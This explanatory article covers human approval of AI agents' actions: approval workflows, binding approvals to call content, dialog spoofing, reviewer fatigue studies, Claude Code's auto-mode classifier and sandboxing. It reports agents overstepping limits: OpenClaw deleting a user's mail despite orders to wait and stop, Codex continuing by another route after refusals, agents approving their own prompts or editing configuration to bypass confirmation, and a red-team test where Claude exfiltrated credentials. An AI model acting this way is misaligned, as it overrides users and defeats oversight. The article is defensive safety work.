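Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, shows the sequence with an expense claim. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a claim of $480:

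1. The application starts a workflow, a program that runs in fixed steps, and gives it the amount, a description and the name of the person claiming.
2. The workflow checks the claim and stops if the amount is zero or less.
3. It reports that the claim is waiting, and the application adds the claim to a list of pending approvals.
4. A function called `waitForApproval()` halts the workflow.
5. A manager approves or rejects the claim. The application records a reason and, for an approval, the manager's name and the time.
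6. If the manager approved, the workflow processes the claim. If not, it stops with an error.

Once the model has proposed the payment, nothing it writes can bypass `waitForApproval()`, because the function waits for a signal from the application and doesn't read the model's output. The workflow also keeps its own copy of the claim, so the model can't change the amount while the manager is deciding. This protection depends on the agent having no other tool that can pay the claim.

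Cloudflare stores the halted workflow, which can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Most requests need a shorter limit. The expense example allows seven days, and the guide suggests sending a reminder after four hours and referring the request to a more senior manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers in time, the guide's timeout example reports an error and stops.

In the sample code, the list of pending approvals uses zero as a placeholder for the amount of every claim, with a comment that the real figure would come from the workflow. If a developer copied the code without changing that line, managers would see zero in that field, although the description beside it would still contain the right amount.

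The Model Context Protocol leaves the design of this step to each application. Its general principles call for the user's consent before any tool runs, but its page on tools states only that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In technical standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. The July 2026 version keeps SHOULD for the human and uses MUST for the routine technical data that accompanies every request. An agent can therefore follow the protocol's rules on tools and still run some of them without asking, so a user has to check what a particular product does.

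### Telling the model to ask first

A user can also simply tell the model to ask before it acts. This often works, but the instruction is only part of the text the model reads. If the model outputs the tool call anyway, the harness runs it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a failure on X in February 2026. She had given OpenClaw access to her email. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail without asking.

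Willison also describes Yue's screenshot of the conversation, in which she asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. One command included a note about trashing everything in the inbox older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes there.

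Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue. She had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she said the instruction disappeared when the software compacted the session. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that everything the agent reads counts towards the session's length limit, so a large inbox can trigger compaction by itself.

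This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Yue had tried to remove every standing instruction to be proactive, but according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is weak evidence against compaction, because her question restated the instruction.

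All the evidence for the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, which agree on the main events. Some retellings go beyond this evidence. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford says that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent itself reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and people can usually restore mail from an archive or trash folder.

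### What a software pause would have changed

OpenClaw already had such a pause. *Exec approvals*, a page of its documentation as it stood on February 21, 2026, describes a dialog that shows the command, its arguments and the folder it will run in. The user can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it. If nobody decides before the time limit, OpenClaw denies the command. Yue doesn't say in her posts how she had set this feature, but the commands ran without pausing for approval, so either it was off or her settings already allowed them.

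If OpenClaw had held each command for approval, the rule would have been in the harness rather than in the conversation. The agent would then have had to wait before its first deletion, even if compaction had removed the instruction. OpenClaw could also forward approval requests to a chat, where Yue could have refused from her phone. If she had been away from her phone, the request would have expired and the mail would not have been deleted. Because only an instruction was in place, the deletions continued until she intervened.

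The pause might not have saved everything, because one approval could have covered hundreds of messages. Another note in the screenshot described a loop that would continue until all the old mail was gone. The dialog listed the command and its arguments, but not how many emails it would affect. To judge the request, Yue would have needed a preview that counted the affected emails.

After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a file called `MEMORY.md`. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file effectively survives compaction, which makes it a better place for the rule than the chat. The rule is still an instruction that the model may fail to follow. Readers also told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All her messages contained other words, which may be why none of them worked.

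OpenClaw's pause is still optional. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's real machine, outside a sandbox, without asking, according to the current version of its *Exec approvals*. A new user who types "confirm before acting" is therefore only instructing the model, and has to change a setting to get a pause that the software enforces.

### Binding an approval to its content

Holding a call is useless if the call can change after the person approves it. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, gives the example of an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. With some illustrative figures, the two versions might look like this:

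| | Approved at 10:00 | Proposed at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Hartley Pumps | Hartley Pumps |
| Quantity | 4 | 40 |
| Total | £4,800 | £48,000 |
| Deliver to | The Leeds plant | A warehouse in Hull |

The harness saves the complete call, including the supplier, quantity, total and address, together with the employee's answer, so that the approval applies only to that call. If it recorded only that the employee approved "the pump order", it would place the second order based on the first approval.

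The harness can then carry out the saved copy and ignore anything the model outputs later. The supplier receives an order for four pumps, and to order 40, the agent has to propose a new purchase and wait for approval again. If a separate service places the order, the harness can send it a fingerprint of the approved call, which is a short code computed from all the call's details. It can also sign the fingerprint so that nobody can replace it. The service then computes the fingerprint of the order it is about to place and refuses if the two differ.

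An exact match can be too strict. If a delivery charge raises the price by £3, few employees would want a second request. Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* allows such changes only if the original approval explicitly permitted them. The dialog could therefore show "up to £5,000", and the harness would accept any total within that limit. The harness shouldn't let the model decide afterwards which changes are too small to matter, since a model misdirected by an attacker could classify any change as small.

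#### The precedent in payments

European law already requires a form of binding for remote electronic payments. The requirement is part of the EU's rules on strong customer authentication, which set out how banks must check that a customer has authorised a payment. According to Gervais's summary of Article 5, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code is no longer valid.

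This rule would block the second pump order because the total rose from £4,800 to £48,000. But if the agent had changed only the address, the amount and payee would be the same, so the code would remain valid and the pumps would go to Hull. The rule protects only the terms of the payment, whereas an approval for an agent has to cover every term the user would care about, which for a purchase includes what arrives and where.

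Gervais also points to Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard in which the browser shows the payment details. The party checking the payment then compares the signed details with the transaction it expects. The draft covers the case where a merchant gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser. A similar problem can arise in an agent's harness if one program builds the dialog and another carries out the call.

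#### Files that change after approval

A call can stay the same while something it refers to changes. If a user approves sending `report.csv` to an auditor, the agent could rewrite the file before sending the email, and the arguments would still match. The harness therefore has to save the attachment itself, or its fingerprint, along with the call.

OpenClaw does something similar for commands. When a user approves a command that runs a script, OpenClaw records the exact arguments, the folder and, where it can, the script file. If the script changes before the command runs, OpenClaw doesn't run it. If it can't identify exactly one file to record, it won't create an approval for the command. OpenClaw calls this a best-effort measure, because a script can load other files while it runs.

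#### Expiry

Approvals need two time limits. The first is how long a request may wait for an answer, which Cloudflare sets at seven days. The second should set how long an approval stays valid. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute approval for a narrowly defined action is easier to audit than permission that lasts all afternoon. An expense claim from last week is probably still correct, but a supplier's price or a list of old files may not be. When someone answers days later, the harness should rebuild the preview and ask again if anything important has changed.

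A permission for one payment should also work only once. Suppose the harness places the order for four pumps, but the connection drops before the supplier's confirmation arrives. If the harness tries again, the company may receive eight. The harness can attach an identifier to the approved order so that the supplier's system recognises the second attempt as a repeat. It should mark the approval as used when it first sends the order, because otherwise the approval could be used again before a reply arrives.

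OpenClaw also cancels a pending approval for some remote commands when the user closes the conversation turn that produced it, so clicking "approve" on an old message can't restart a job the user has abandoned.

### Proof of presence and proof of approval

Some companies want a face scan or fingerprint before an agent does anything sensitive. Tsipursky reports that Oracle plans to let its customers require a biometric check from an authorised employee. This makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to approve a transfer, but it doesn't establish whether the employee agreed to the transfer.

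Gervais separates what a system may have established:

- The biometric sample matches the one the employee enrolled.
- The sample came from a living person at that moment, rather than from a recording.
- The employee deliberately approved this file going to this recipient.

A confirmation can show that somebody is present, that they mean to log in, or that they approve a particular action. WebAuthn, a web standard for signing in with a security key or a phone, treats a touch on the device as a test of presence. The touch shows that somebody interacted with the device, but not what was on the screen or whether they read it. A front-facing camera can capture a face while the owner is doing something else, so the US standards body NIST requires a further step, such as tapping a button, to show that the person meant to log in. That step still doesn't show that they agreed to a particular purchase.

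In the pump example, the employee's face is the same at 10:00 and at 10:02, so a system that repeated the face scan before placing the second order would get a match and still buy 36 pumps she never agreed to. The scan becomes useful when the system links it to the saved call, as evidence of who approved those exact terms.

Tsipursky recommends that the record of a confirmation include the agent's identity and the limits of its authority, the person who decided, the version of the transaction on their screen, and the result. Gervais adds that the record should distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier permission, because labeling both "human-approved" would mislead anyone investigating a mistake. In Cloudflare's sample, the `approve` function accepts the approver's name from whichever program calls it, so the record could name someone who didn't approve the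 action. Developers who want reliable records should take the name from a verified login instead.

Gervais and Tsipursky write as outside commentators and offer no measurements, but anyone can test a product against their advice. A tester can approve a transfer, change the recipient before it runs, and check whether the system refuses. The tester can then repeat the check after swapping a file, widening the permissions or letting the approval expire, and can also try to use one approval twice.

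### Building the dialog from the call

The person decides based on what the dialog shows, so a confirmation works only if the dialog is accurate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx found that attackers can make approval dialogs misdescribe the action being approved. Anthropic classified their report as informational, and Microsoft closed a report without a fix because the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

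The remedy is to build the dialog from the structured tool call. Gervais recommends taking the critical details from the same description that the software will enforce when it acts. For an email, the harness fills in a fixed form, labelled "To", "Subject", "Message" and "Attachments", from the arguments of the `send_mail` call, and it sends the email from those same arguments. Any text the model writes to recommend the email belongs in a separate box with a label such as "The agent's explanation", so that users don't mistake it for facts the software has checked.

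The arguments can still contain text that an attacker influenced. A subject line might include the words "already approved by IT". The harness should show every value as plain text, with no formatting, links or images, and keep it visibly separate from the form's own labels. When a value is long, such as a message of several pages, the recipient and attachments should stay on screen next to the buttons while the user scrolls. Checkmarx likewise recommends clearer dialogs, limits on their length and checks on the text that goes into them, but says that no single fix is enough.

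This method works better for tools whose arguments are separate and specific. A `send_mail` call has separate arguments for the recipient and the message, so the dialog can label each one correctly. A `run_command` call may have a single argument that contains a long line of code, and even an accurate dialog could only reproduce that line. Developers can make approval easier by offering narrower tools. For example, a `delete_files` tool with arguments for the folder and the minimum age of the files would produce a dialog that most people could understand.

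### How current products ask

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks the user before making purchases and has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, such as a bank's. As OpenAI described it in November 2025, Watch Mode warns the user that the site is sensitive and requires them to keep the tab active while the agent works. The agent pauses if they switch to another tab.

Watch Mode is closer to a presence check than to a confirmation. The user can see each step and intervene, but the agent doesn't wait for agreement before every click, and the tab can be active without anyone looking at it. OpenAI compares watching the agent to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The pause is most useful when someone leaves to do something else, because the agent stops without them having to decide anything. OpenAI's Atlas browser also has a logged-out mode, where the agent starts without access to the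 user's accounts, so it has less to ask about.

Google designed Gemini's agent to ask before high-impact actions. Anthropic's Claude Code leaves more routine decisions to software. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode, which asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Since version 2.1.283, new sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. Most users of a recent version will therefore see far fewer questions than they might expect from the phrase "human in the loop".

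That may be a reasonable trade for code, where a developer can often undo a bad edit, but it would be harder to defend for a browser agent that spends money. A log should also record whether the user or the second model allowed each action, because the model's approval isn't the user's.

### Ways to lose the pause

**Standing permission.** Many confirmation dialogs include an option to skip future confirmations. In Claude Code the option is "Yes, and don't ask again", which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists for different types of tool. The scope of the permission depends on what the software saves. In OpenClaw, "always allow" covers a command only with the same arguments in the same folder, but it covers an MCP tool with any arguments. A user who picks it when a tool called `publish_page` is about to publish a harmless page therefore also approves any other page the agent publishes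 with that tool. Gemini CLI's `trust` setting, which mattered in the calendar theft, covers every tool on a server.

A dialog can reduce this risk by showing the scope beside the button, as in "always allow mail to this address", and by leaving the option out for actions that are hard to reverse. OpenClaw also has an `always` setting, which prompts the user about every command even if they have granted standing permission.

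An agent that works overnight will sometimes ask for confirmation when nobody is awake to answer. By default, OpenClaw denies the command if it can't reach a user or the request times out, but the owner can choose a fallback that lets the command run. With that fallback, the confirmation protects users only while they are present, which is also when they are most likely to notice a problem.

A developer can create the same weakness by accident. In Cloudflare's guide, the timeout example treats an empty answer as an expired request and stops, but the main expense example doesn't check for an empty answer before it processes the claim. If a timeout returns an empty answer, as the timeout example implies, the claim would go through after seven days without anyone looking at it. Code should continue only after an explicit approval and treat everything else as a refusal.

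The overnight agent doesn't have to stop working. It can set the held call aside and continue with tasks that don't depend on it.

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the pointer. If the approval dialog appears on that screen, the agent may be able to approve its own request by clicking the button. It wouldn't need hostile intent to do this, since clicking "Allow" is an obvious way to get past a box that blocks the task.

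On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of the screenshots that its own screen tool takes, and blocks that tool's clicks and typing while an approval is pending. These guards don't cover an agent that works through a browser or through other automation software on the same machine. OpenClaw therefore warns against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer use for a model that the user doesn't trust.

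The approval button is safer somewhere the agent can't access, such as on the user's phone or in an account whose password the agent doesn't have. Sending the request to a chat isn't enough if the agent can post there in the user's name. The service that receives the answer should check that the approval came from the user's login and reject it if it came from the agent's.

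## Whether people read what they approve

Even when the harness holds the right tool call and displays it accurately, the user may click "Allow" without reading it. A confirmation prevents harm only if four premises hold:

1. The person looks at the request.
2. They understand what the tool call will do.
3. They can tell a harmful call from a harmless one.
4. They are willing to refuse.

If any of these fails, the agent carries out the harmful action, and the log records that a person approved it.

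### What an approval rate measures

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people read what they approve. If three of 100 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A careless reviewer who approved those three and refused three harmless ones would have the same rate. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

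Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People do reject what they are shown in some dialogs, then, but a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. They have much less to disagree with in a command that runs the project's tests.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they show people turning the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

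Automatic approval also grows with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, it rose from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Anthropic cautions that some of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked about each action by default. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Some may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That can work for code, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

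### Do people look?

Many developers admit that they don't always read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, the overall approval rate is a poor guide to how people treat the requests that matter most.

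Anthropic tested this through a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

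The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real project. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue. The low starting point is just as important, since more than four in five testers missed the command before seeing many prompts.

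### Do people understand the request?

A person can read a whole prompt without learning what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the agent gave an uninformative prompt, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py` with no indication of what the script would do.

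Previews of a command's effects can address this premise, but they don't settle the others, as an experiment with plain-language requests shows.

### Can people tell which requests are harmful?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions: 11 that were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them. Every request described the action in ordinary words, including any recipient or amount.

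One group of 34 people had to decide on all 18 actions. They approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, spending about eight seconds on each decision on average. That rate depends partly on what counts as overreach. The agent's call to the airport to confirm a flight was counted, but 30 of the 34 approved it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

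Another group of 44 people answered only ten requests because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. They were still asked about all seven overreaching actions and approved 46.1% of them. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half therefore brought no visible improvement. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that people can make these mistakes without being tired.

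More experienced programmers catch more defects but still miss many. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects in an agent's code. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would have caught few of the failures.

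In the same study, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when they had one correct result in between. This suggests that alertness can fade quickly, though the second figure comes from only six people, and finding a defect in code differs from judging a tool call. Still, agents usually produce many harmless requests in a row, the condition in which these reviewers did worst.

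### Are people willing to refuse?

Refusing takes time, and the person deciding often has a deadline. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. The researchers recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action.

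People can also put off a decision and then say yes. Before the simulated day began, Yan had a third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them. This rate was higher than in the other groups, but it covers only those actions, and the experiment can't show why it was higher. A user who chooses "ask" as a cautious middle option still has to reject an action to block it.

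People do step in when they see an agent do something unexpected. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative website designs and found that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the designs when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect. Supervision also narrowed their attention and increased their mental workload, so it would be hard to keep up all day.

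### Lessons from browser warnings

Security researchers had earlier studied the same problem in web browsers. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent fraudulent emails to 60 participants in a laboratory study, and 97% fell for at least one. Some participants saw a warning that interrupted them before they could use the fraudulent site, and 79% of them heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning that let them carry on.

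*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a tenth of Firefox's. When the browser couldn't verify that a connection was secure, they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings and a third of Firefox's. The browsers had different users, but the researchers concluded that a warning's design can strongly affect what people do.

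Even a good warning becomes less effective when people see it repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell, then partly recovered between days. They also ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, in which people heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

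These results are evidence that people heed some warnings, but they don't transfer directly to agents. A browser shows a malware warning because it has found a specific reason for suspicion. An agent often asks for permission only because it is about to use a certain type of tool, and it may ask dozens of times a day. A prompt that appeared only when something was unusual would be more like the browser warnings that people heeded.

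### Asking less often

A reviewer could catch more harmful actions if asked to approve fewer actions overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful. If the harness asks about all 1,000, the tired reviewer catches each harmful action 20% of the time. If it asks about only 30, the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones among them.

| What the harness asks about | Harmful actions the reviewer sees | Chance of catching each | Average number caught |
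|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 30 actions, including both harmful ones | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 30 actions, including one harmful one | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 30 actions, including neither | 0 | 90% | 0 |

If the 30 actions include both harmful ones, the reviewer catches more than four times as many harmful actions as before and answers 970 fewer questions. If the selection leaves both out, the reviewer can't catch either, which is worse than asking about everything. To match the result of asking about everything, the selection has to include each harmful action about 22% of the time, because 90% of 22% is roughly 20%. Choosing 30 actions at random would include each one only 3% of the time.

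The jump to 90% is generous. Suppose instead, using Anthropic's figures, that reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the two harmful actions could fall anywhere, someone who answered all 1,000 prompts would catch about 0.1 of them on average. Someone who saw 30 well-chosen prompts would catch 0.34, about three times as many, but would still miss most of the harm. Systems that ask less often also need clearer requests and reviewers who know what to look for.

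Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for a set number of requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, a reviewer who had to check every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that asking more can reduce safety, but not how many requests it would take for a real reviewer.

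### Letting a second model answer

A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary. Claude Code's auto mode tries to reduce them by using software and a second model to determine which actions may run.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug and publish the result. Fixed rules let the agent read files and search the project without review. They also let it edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can check and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

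The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same information more carefully. To keep the classifier from being misled, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

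Anthropic has published several error rates, which measure different things. A false negative is a dangerous action that the system allows, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks.

| Test | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
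| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Attacks designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements | – |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At the published rates, auto mode would stop about 1.7 of the two harmful actions in the invented example and wrongly block about four of the other 998, without a person reading any of the requests.

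Auto mode also compares well with people. It blocked 89% of the commands in the tester study, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance stayed about the same as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

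Auto mode brings a new kind of error, in which the classifier treats a vague request as consent. A user who reviewed the action carefully would know what they had meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

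In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks where the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through most of the unauthorised actions and blocked many harmless ones. Some of the failures never reached the classifier, because the agent achieved the same effect by editing files inside the project, which fixed rules exempt from review. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rates don't describe everyday use, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the result shows that the fixed rules can matter as much as the model that does the reviewing.

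Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For someone who would otherwise approve every prompt without reading it or turn the prompts off, the evidence favours auto mode. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although the published safety data covers only Claude Code.

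### What review costs

Human review can cost more than running the model. In a McKinsey finding that Pan cites in The Business Times, human oversight made up 70% to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs, and tokens only 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving review would cut variable costs by over a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about an eighth at most.

The figure is for one agent, and Pan doesn't say what the reviewers did or how many mistakes they caught. A bank could reasonably pay that much if its reviewers stopped expensive errors. Pan suggests gathering evidence on where a checkpoint catches serious problems or changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. He also accepts that a bank may keep a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

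### What European law expects of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces.

The requirement covers AI used for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI that is a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. It would not normally cover an assistant that reschedules meetings, but it probably would if an employer used the same assistant to rank applicants.

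These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a long series of unread prompts would be a poor way to meet it. Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, including the defects they had missed. Participants' confidence hardly changed in the second round, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but showing reviewers their own mistakes is a promising way to make them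 more careful.

A company can create such feedback by planting harmless test requests among the real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that when reviewers miss these tests, the company could give them a break, other work or more training. It also recommends sharing long reviews among several people and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. A planted request must do nothing if someone approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text on the screen was dangerous.

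## Limiting what the agent is able to do

An agent can't take an action it has no tool for, even if the user approves every request. If an office assistant has no tool for deleting files, neither a careless click nor an invitation containing malicious instructions can make it delete any. Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access its current job requires, and only for as long as the job lasts.

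### Forms of least privilege

The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer tools. An assistant that only answers questions about the calendar needs `read_calendar` but not `send_mail`. The set of tools can also change with each request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports results for a defence in which a language model selects the tools the user's request needs, and the agent can't use any others. The test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated jobs such as banking and workplace chat. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with this defence and 14.1% with the benchmark's built-in defence alone.

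If the agent needs a tool, the harness can restrict the arguments that the tool accepts. It might let `send_mail` write only to colleagues, or let a database tool run only one prepared query, in which the agent fills in the customer's number. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, can give the agent read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access with deletion blocked.

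A credential is the key or token a program presents to a service to act there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. An agent's credential should therefore cover one task and expire soon after the task ends.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles the agent's requests to the code-hosting service GitHub. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading code only to the branch the user chose, and then adds the real GitHub token to the request. A hostile instruction to steal that token would fail because the token is never in the sandbox.

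Anthropic explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In Claude Code, the operating system applies the limits to every command the agent runs and any program those commands start. The agent can edit files in the project folder and connect to approved servers, and it asks the user only when it needs something else.

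In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure does not measure accidents, though fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue.

A cap limits how much an agent can do, rather than which types of action it can take. If a shopping agent has a cap of £200 a week and is deceived, it can waste at most that much each week. Caps on messages or deletions work the same way. Caps are much less useful against data theft, since one email can contain a year of calendar entries.

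An agent can also browse without the user's logins, as in the logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser. A hostile page can't make such an agent transfer money from the user's bank account, because the agent isn't logged in to the bank's website. The agent can still compare prices and read reviews, but it can't check the user's orders.

### Why a limit holds when everyone is deceived

Like the cap on customer refunds described earlier, these limits don't require anyone to recognise an attack.

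An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why it matters to limit what an agent can do. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat attempts, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

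Training the agent to resist injected text was little help, because the instruction came from its own user. A confirmation request would have gone to that same user, who had just agreed to run the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the connection and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

The agent must not be able to change the limit. Trail of Bits mentions earlier attacks on coding agents that bypassed user confirmation by changing the configuration. A settings file in the project folder is therefore a poor place for the limit if the agent can edit that folder.

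The limit also has to apply before the agent's software reads anything. Claude Code used to read a project's settings, and could run commands they contained, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this, and Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

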